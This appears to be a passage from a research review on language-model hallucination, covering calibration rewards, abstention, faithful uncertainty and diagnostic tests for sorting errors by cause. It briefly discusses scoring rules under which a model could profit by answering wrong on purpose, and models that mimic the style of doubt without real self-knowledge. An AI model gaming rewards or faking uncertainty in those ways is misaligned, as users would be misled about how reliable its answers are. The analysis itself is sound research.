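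A model that states 90% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, for an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, it earns 0.51 or −0.09, for an average of 0.09, the highest possible for that answer. A model that states the true probability *p* that its answer is right earns *p*² on average, so the scoring also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

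A logarithmic penalty also makes honest confidence the best policy for a given answer, but it has no upper limit, so a model can sometimes earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. In the example above, an honest answer with 30% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average, while an answer the model knew to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn zero. With the Brier score, the deliberately wrong answer still earns zero, but the honest one earns 0.09 on average. Damani and colleagues prove their result for bounded penalties like the Brier score.

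In experiments, RLCR improved calibration considerably without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the model had not trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. A user or developer can choose a confidence cut-off to suit the task, so the same model can serve both someone who wants ideas and a pharmacist, who needs a higher cut-off.

The reward also encourages discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence averages a reward of 0.36. An equally accurate model that reports 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one averages 0.6. A model with no internal signal of when it is wrong can't reach the higher reward, however long it trains.

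### When there is nothing to retrieve

OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA suggests that commercial training can also reduce guessing. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers than the older o4-mini and only two fewer right ones, so extra knowledge can't explain the improvement. By Artificial Analysis's formula, the hallucination rate fell from 99% to 33%. The two models differ in many ways, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the reward.

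OpenAI's August 2025 announcement of GPT-5 describes a test in which missing knowledge matters even less. The company asked models questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, without showing them the charts. The older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

A question such as which line in a chart is highest can't be answered without the chart, even by recalling more facts. The right response is to say that the image is missing. Retrieval failure can't explain why o3 answered anyway, so this is some of the clearest evidence for the boundary account.

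It is also an easy case for training, because the prompt shows that the image is missing. When a user asks for an obscure birthday, nothing in the prompt shows whether the model has stored the date. Training can therefore stop a model from describing missing images without stopping it from inventing birthdays.

### Training that teaches invention

Training can also make hallucination worse. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on short factual questions and varied the share whose answers it did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. Its errors about things it had known before increased in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it learned.

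A likely reason is that each unfamiliar example rewards the model for an answer that its own knowledge doesn't support. The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to give unsupported answers. A developer who attributes a wrong answer to missing knowledge and trains the model on the correct fact could therefore make other answers worse.

Stopping training early limits the damage, because the model learns the familiar examples first. Yona and colleagues list two other remedies, regularization and careful filtering of the training data, and cite the 2024 paper and a 2026 one by Kaplan and colleagues. Regularization limits how far the new training can move the model from its previous state. Filtering removes examples that the model can't already answer, which protects its honesty but means it doesn't learn those facts. A document supplied with the question can provide those facts without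 this risk.

A developer could try to fix this by replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know", but that label is correct only for a particular model at a particular time. If the developer reuses the examples on a larger model that has stored the facts, the training teaches that model to answer "I don't know" anyway. Yona and colleagues call this the "bootstrapping paradox". The developer has to find out which facts a model has stored before writing the labels, and training may change which facts are stored. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem because the reward depends on the current model's answers.

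### Keeping the answer and wording the doubt

Abstention always withholds some right answers, and in the simulation by Yona and colleagues it withheld about half of them. They propose that the model keep the answer and express its doubt in words, which they call faithful uncertainty. For example, the model might say that a Canadian reality series probably first aired on a certain American station but that it isn't sure.

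The proposal compares two quantities. Intrinsic uncertainty is how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if someone asks again. Linguistic uncertainty is how much doubt its wording expresses. An earlier paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measures how closely they match:

*faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence*

Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree with the one given. If the model names the same station in six of ten attempts and other stations in the rest, its confidence in that station is 0.6. An answer stated without a hedge has a decisiveness of 1, so the gap is 0.4 and faithfulness, which is 1 minus the gap, is 0.6. Adding "probably" might lower decisiveness to about 0.6, which would close the gap.

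Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 60% confidence, and 60 of them are right. Under a strict limit on errors, the model would have to withhold all 100. With faithful uncertainty, it gives the user all 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and marks them as doubtful. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who earns trust by distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis that still needs testing.

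The hedged answers give a good lead to a user who can check the station in a minute, but a user who copies 100 of them into a spreadsheet without the hedges has 40 errors.

### Whether the target is within reach

Yona and colleagues think faithful uncertainty is feasible because it requires a model's words to match the model's own state, not the outside world. A model may be unable to verify an answer, but its weights determine how likely it is to repeat that answer. In their view, the model already contains everything it needs for the task.

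A model's weights may determine a quantity that the model can't use while writing a reply. A researcher can measure the model's confidence by asking the same question 20 times, but in any one reply the model has only its current internal activity. The Gemma experiments showed that this activity can contain a signal that doesn't affect what the model writes. Developers can still produce unlimited training data for this task without knowing any true answers, because they can find the correct level of doubt by sampling repeatedly.

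A more serious objection is that a model can meet this target without becoming more useful. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, without hedging, is perfectly faithful. Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few answers, so a developer could raise faithfulness by making the model more consistent without making it more accurate or more likely to express doubt. Yona and colleagues accept that some confident errors, which they call "honest mistakes", will remain, and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

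The user also needs the model's confidence to be calibrated. If the model is right only 20% of the time when it is 60% confident, "probably" accurately reflects its confidence but misleads the user about how likely the answer is to be true. Faithful wording therefore complements work on calibration and knowledge but can't replace either.

### Results so far

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) found that leading models usually sounded decisive even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question. Researchers have since tried, through training and prompting, to make the confidence models express match the consistency of their answers.

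In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema and colleagues sample a model's answers to each question, measure how well they agree, and add a matching hedge such as "possibly" or "likely". They then train the model on these hedged answers. Because the training data comes from the model itself, nobody has to supply the correct answers, and the training adds no facts. On several sets of questions, it substantially narrowed the gap between how uncertain the model sounded and how much its answers varied, while accuracy stayed about the same.

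Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) change only the prompt. Their method, *MetaFaith*, uses instructions based on human metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They report that faithfulness improved by up to 61% and that human judges preferred the new replies to the originals 83% of the time. Yona and colleagues also cite work by Ji and colleagues, who adjust a model's internal activity directly, and two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models.

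These experiments show that models can learn to express doubt better. When accuracy is unchanged, they give about as many wrong answers as before, but more of those answers come with a warning. A count of all false answers, hedged or not, would not show this improvement.

### Learning only the style of doubt

A model could also learn to sound uncertain without using any information about its own state. Yona and colleagues describe a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. It would look faithful on average, because models are less certain about rare things. But it would hedge on an obscure fact it had learned well, and answer without hedging when asked for a detail it didn't know about a famous person. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the second error when it gave a false answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers.

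Researchers can test whether a model uses information about itself when it hedges by comparing two models that know different obscure facts. If each model hedges on the facts it lacks, it is probably using such information, but if both hedge on the same questions regardless of which facts they have stored, they have probably learned to recognize what a hard question looks like. In another test, called concept injection, researchers alter a model's internal activity in a known way and check whether its report changes to match. Yona and colleagues also mention games that a model can win only by judging its own confidence well.

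A hedge based on the subject's rarity has some value, just as searching only for rare subjects worked better for Mallen and colleagues than always or never searching. But it can fail when the questions change, and a user can't tell from the wording whether a hedge is based on rarity.

Even a genuine signal of uncertainty may be too vague to act on. A model can be uncertain because the question is ambiguous, because it lacks the fact, or because it's unclear what answer its developer wants. Replying "It depends what you mean" lets the user clarify an ambiguous question, and "I don't recall" suggests looking up a missing fact, but a single confidence number isn't enough to choose between these replies.

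### Whether users will accept doubt

Many users may prefer a confident answer. If human raters score confident answers higher, post-training will remove hedges, even if the model learned them well in an earlier stage of training. Yona and colleagues reply that they are not asking for doubt in creative work, and that a model can hedge only the one date or line of code that is uncertain.

That reply addresses the complaint that hedging is tiresome, but not the finding that many people chose confident or unmarked falsehoods over an admission of ignorance. Raters often don't know whether an answer is true, so they can see the drawback of a hedge but not its benefit. The judges in the MetaFaith experiment preferred the hedged answers, which suggests that the preference for confidence is not fixed and may depend on whether people know that a model's unhedged statements are often wrong. Developers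 could test this by telling raters which answers were false before asking them to choose.

Current tests give developers little reason to train models to admit doubt. One grading example in AA-Omniscience uses the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply is that the model doesn't know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the reply is graded as not attempted, so it gets the same score as "I don't know". A test that scored the stated confidence of each answer, as RLCR does in training, could give credit for the useful part of such a reply. Artificial Analysis already asks models for a confidence figure on another of its tests, HLE-Diamond, but the score it reports there depends only on whether the answer is right.

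## How to find out which failure occurred and choose the fix

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact, failed to recall it, reasoned badly or should have declined. A developer can narrow this down by repeating the question and changing one thing at a time, which works even for commercial models whose weights are secret. Suppose a user asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a model answers "The Stone Roses" instead of Oasis.

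It helps to check first whether the answer is wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), researchers sorted 160 distinct claims that an automated checker had flagged as contradicting European heart guidelines. With a clinical expert's help, they confirmed only 59 as hallucinations. Another 37 followed a different edition of the guidelines. The useful step for those 37 is to settle which edition applies, since they would not be fixed by training the model to stop inventing things.

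### Six tests for one wrong answer

The easiest test is to ask the question several more times in different words, with thinking off. If some of the answers are Oasis, the model probably has the fact stored but recalls it unreliably. If it names a different wrong band each time, it is probably guessing. If it always names the Stone Roses, it may have learned a falsehood or may be following a strong association, and repeating the question won't show which. A single right answer can be luck. A model that guesses afresh each time, with a 10% chance of being right, has a 69% chance of at least one right answer in 11 attempts, so the share of right answers is better evidence than whether one appears.

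Next, the developer can run the encoding test that Calderon and colleagues use, by giving the model an encyclopedia article on Oasis that is cut off just before the name of the club. If the model continues with "the Boardwalk", it has probably stored the fact. The developer turns thinking off for this test, because the model could otherwise work out the answer from other facts. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the model may have learned the fact from a different text.

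A multiple-choice question listing four bands tests whether the model recognises the answer. Calderon and colleagues asked each such question eight times, with the right option in each position twice, so always picking the first option would not help. Random guessing would get more than four of the eight right only about 3% of the time. But a model that always picks the most famous band would be right every time in this example without knowing anything about the Boardwalk.

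Removing Oasis from the list is a useful control. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes a similar test that removes the right option and lets the model abstain for zero points. Under the prompt's scoring rules, a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.5, 1 or 2. A model that still picks a band from the shortened list will choose without a good reason, so its earlier success is weaker evidence of what it knows.

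If the model gets the question right only with thinking on, thinking may have helped it either recall the fact or infer it. The Boardwalk question leaves little to infer, so recall is more likely. For a question with several steps, the developer can ask about each fact separately. If the model gets every fact right but the conclusion wrong, the failure is in the inference. A model that fails even with thinking on may still have the fact stored, because thinking recovers only some stored facts.

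The developer can then supply a page that states the answer. A right answer shows that the model can use the fact when given it, but not whether the fact was already in the weights. A wrong answer means that the model misread the page or relied on its weights instead. To check that a right answer came from the page, the developer can delete the relevant detail and ask again. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models with and without the relevant detail. The models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the detail was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was present.

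### What a stated penalty can reveal

The last test is to let the model abstain and tell it the penalty for a wrong answer. If it now declines to answer the Boardwalk question, it seems to have had some internal signal that its earlier answer was a guess. But it may only be abstaining because the prompt now allows it.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with prompts that, following Kalai and colleagues, stated how confident a model should be before it answers. At a threshold of 75%, Moon added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

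A single abstention is therefore weak evidence. Asking the same question at several thresholds is better, because it shows whether the model becomes more cautious as the threshold rises. The model should never decline at a low threshold and answer at a higher one, since its chance of being right hasn't changed. Without the added line, one of Moon's models made inconsistent decisions of this kind on 40% of the questions.

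A model that keeps answering is also hard to interpret, since it may fail to detect that it is likely to be wrong, or may detect this and answer anyway. Moon distinguished between these possibilities by telling the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold for answering. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, so these models would have kept answering badly even if they had known exactly how likely they were to be right.

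Larger models have also ignored stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models prompts that set a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to such incentives, though not enough. If a model ignores the penalty, the developer can still ask it the same question several times, and disagreement among the answers would show that a usable signal exists.

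### Studies that sort errors by cause

Simhi and colleagues used repeated questions to distinguish errors a model makes because it doesn't know a fact from errors it makes despite knowing it. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each model every trivia question six times. They classed a model as ignorant of a fact if all six answers were wrong and as knowing it if all six were right. They left out questions with mixed results.

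They then changed the prompt for the known questions, for example by adding a persona, a few wrong answers to other questions, or an instruction to be truthful. With these prompts, the models got 4% to 24% of the questions wrong. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

To test whether the two groups needed different fixes, the researchers told the models to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. Part of that gap follows from how they chose the groups. The model had already answered every question in the group of errors despite knowledge correctly six times, so almost any change to the misleading prompt might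 have restored the right answer.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a different check called steering, which changes the model's internal activity without adding facts. They calculated the average difference in activity between right and wrong answers, then shifted the model's activity toward that of right answers. On one set of trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer and 5% to 7% of those it made because it didn't know. The distinction seems real, but the labels are imperfect and steering left most errors in both groups uncorrected.

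Kim and colleagues test an error by rewording the prompt and changing the settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah. If no variant produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a "confabulation". They tried 30 rewordings of each question on two open models and found that about ten were enough for fairly stable labels.

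Allowing doubt changed the results a great deal:

| Instructions used in the test | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One version also invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Almost all the confabulations became expressions of uncertainty. This fits the boundary account, since the models had no right answer to give but could express uncertainty when prompted to. However, the new label requires only one expression of doubt across all versions of a question, so the result doesn't show that the models would express uncertainty reliably.

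Kim and colleagues also tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Only the methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the confabulations they detected, and that share was only about 20%, which is low if these errors come from missing facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact, which is why the document test needs a page known to state the answer.

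Şenol and colleagues start from the type of question instead of the error. Their 3,000 questions ask about invented things, events after the model's training, obscure facts, and details blacked out of a supplied document, with 750 of each. They combine three measures into one score:

*score = 0.30 × share of replies that abstain or hedge + 0.45 × (1 − share confidently wrong) + 0.25 × calibration*

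Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. The low scores were not due to an inability to read the documents. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 questions correctly when the documents contained the details, but came twelfth of 14 overall.

Models that declined to answer questions about invented things also tended to decline questions about recent events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. None of these scores clearly predicted how a model behaved when a detail was missing from a document. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things but first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented things and eleventh on documents. The true relationship is uncertain with only 14 models, but a developer building a search system should test the system directly on details missing from its documents.

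The scores are approximate. When two people checked a sample of replies, they found that models held back about 14 percentage points more often than the automatic classifier had indicated. The classifier was especially poor at recognising hedged answers.

### Where the categories agree and clash

Across the studies, simple fixes worked much more often on errors that a model can correct without new information than on other errors. Simhi and colleagues found this with prompts and steering, and Kim and colleagues found it with published correction methods. Thinking likewise helped far more with facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as stored than with other facts.

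Researchers would classify the same error differently. Suppose a model names the Boardwalk when it continues the article on Oasis, but never names Oasis when someone asks about the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues would call this a recall failure. Simhi and colleagues would call it ignorance, because all six of the model's answers would be wrong. Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation, because their test does not allow extra context. A developer who took "ignorance" to mean that the model had never stored the fact might pay for training text that the model doesn't need.

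Rewording a question also reveals knowledge that repeating it misses. In the six-answer test, Llama gave both right and wrong answers to only 3% of the questions in one trivia set and no right answers to 31%. Kim and colleagues used the same Llama model and one of the same question sets, and classed most wrong answers as semantic illusions. Many errors that Simhi and colleagues attributed to ignorance would probably get a different label under Kim and colleagues' newer test.

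That label may not mean the model knows the fact. The median rate of right answers across the 30 rewordings was 17% for one model and 13% for the other, while Calderon and colleagues require more than half of the answers to be right before they count a fact as known. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not hint at the right answer, but a model could still occasionally answer correctly by luck.

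Researchers also disagree about what varied answers mean. Liew and colleagues treat them as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge, whereas Kim and colleagues think the knowledge is accessible if one of the answers is correct. Both can be right about different questions, so a developer should record whether the answers vary and how often the correct one appears.

### Matching the fix to the failure

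The table shows which fix suits each failure and what can go wrong if a developer chooses a different one.

| Failure | Typical test result | Fix | Harm of a mistaken fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact not encoded | Wrong with the original context, right with a document | A document or search, or abstention if no source exists | Thinking may build a case for a guess, and fine-tuning on the fact may encourage guesses elsewhere |
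| Fact not recalled | Right with the original context, wrong without it | Thinking, or training that improves recall | More training text may repeat what the model has stored, and abstention withholds an answer it could have reached |
| Wrong inference | Right about each fact, wrong about the conclusion | A calculator or other tool, checks on each step, or training on similar problems | More documents add facts the model already had |
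| Document misread | Wrong with the right page in the prompt | Clearer passages, or a check of each claim against the page | More search results give the model more text to misread |
| Boundary not respected | Answers although the detail is missing or its repeated answers conflict | Permission to abstain, and training that rewards abstention or honest confidence | Documents without the answer may encourage more guesses |

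The fix for wrong inference is the least certain, because more thinking does not reliably correct bad reasoning. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on small simulated worlds in which the researchers controlled every fact. GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of questions wrong when it had to report what was in front of it, but 25.3% when it had to predict the effects of events such as fires and floods. Thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors on the reporting questions from 3.7% to 1.7%, but its errors on the prediction questions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%.

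Penalizing wrong answers can make a model abstain on problems it could have solved. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics with different penalties for errors. With no penalty, it got about 89 of every 100 problems right and 11 wrong. A one-point penalty cut the wrong answers to about 6 and left about 88 right. A ten-point penalty cut the wrong answers to about 3 but left only 63 right. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), an even smaller model trained with a penalty of about nine points learned to abstain on problems it had always solved before.

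### What each fix would do for 1,000 facts

To compare the trade-offs, suppose a model faces one question about each of 1,000 facts. It recalls 700 directly and another 185 only with thinking. It has stored 85 more but never recalls them, and it has never stored the remaining 30. Assume it answers every question unless it has learned to abstain, and its guesses are always wrong.

| Change | Errors removed | Right | Wrong | Declined |
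|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Every missing fact stored | At most 30 | At most 730 | At least 270 | 0 |
| Thinking | 185 | 885 | 115 | 0 |
| Perfect abstention | 300 | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Thinking and perfect abstention | 300 | 885 | 0 | 115 |
| Perfect documents | 300 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Perfect abstention and perfect documents both remove every wrong answer, but the documents also produce 300 more right answers. Thinking leaves 115 wrong answers but gives the user 185 more right answers than abstention alone. Storing the missing facts would probably add fewer than 30 right answers. If the model recalled the new facts as readily as the old ones, it would directly answer only about 22 of the questions about them.

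The proportions are similar to those for the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested on Wikipedia facts, though thinking is slightly more effective here than in their results. With 1,000 details from a company's private files, the model would have stored almost none of the facts. Thinking would then remove almost no errors, and the choice would be between giving the model documents and having it abstain.

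Real fixes are also imperfect. If the model relied on search for every question and search gave the right answer 95% of the time, it would get 950 right and 50 wrong. Suppose instead that it declined to answer whenever two of its answers disagreed, and that this worked as well as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, where it removed 14% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. The model would then give 602 right answers and 96 wrong ones, and decline 302 questions. Thinking alone would give 283 more right answers than this method and only 19 more wrong ones.

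### When one answer fails in two ways

In the example, thinking removes 185 of the 300 errors, while abstention and documents each remove all 300. These add up to 785 because the same error can have more than one fix. This supports the objection that looking for a single cause of each hallucination is a mistake.

Studies of errors in real use also support the objection. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports 178 failures in the reviews of 148 British patients. It classes 25 (14%) as factual and 153 (86%) as failures of reasoning about the patient's situation. But 51 of the 153 were cases of overconfidence that led to premature action, which could equally count as boundary failures. Counting them that way lowers the reasoning share to 57%.

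In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025), researchers inspected 200 hallucinations by models that work with images as well as text. They attributed about 16% to misperception and 20% to faulty reasoning, and found both together in about 10%. More than half fitted neither label, so a forced choice between the two would have been wrong or arbitrary for those cases.

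One response is to give each error more than one label. *HACK* records whether the model encodes the relevant fact and, separately, how certain the model is. A high-certainty error about a fact the model encodes needs a different detector from a low-certainty error about a fact it lacks.

Another response is to look for the decisive error, as *DeFA* (2026) does for AI agents, which take many steps to complete a task. For each plausible mistake, a language model judges whether the agent would have succeeded if that mistake had been corrected and the agent had continued from there. If several mistakes qualify, it picks the one that explains the failure most directly.

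For a factual question, the choice of fix under this method depends on whether success means naming Oasis or only avoiding a false answer. A quiz assistant's developer and a medical tool's developer could therefore reasonably choose different fixes for the same error.

The tests are still useful across many answers, though the objection is right about single ones. A developer can take a few hundred questions the model answered wrongly and an equal number it answered correctly, and rerun them under all eight combinations of thinking on or off, the right document present or absent, and abstention allowed or not. Comparing the runs shows how many errors each fix removes that the others leave behind, and how many correct answers each fix would lose.
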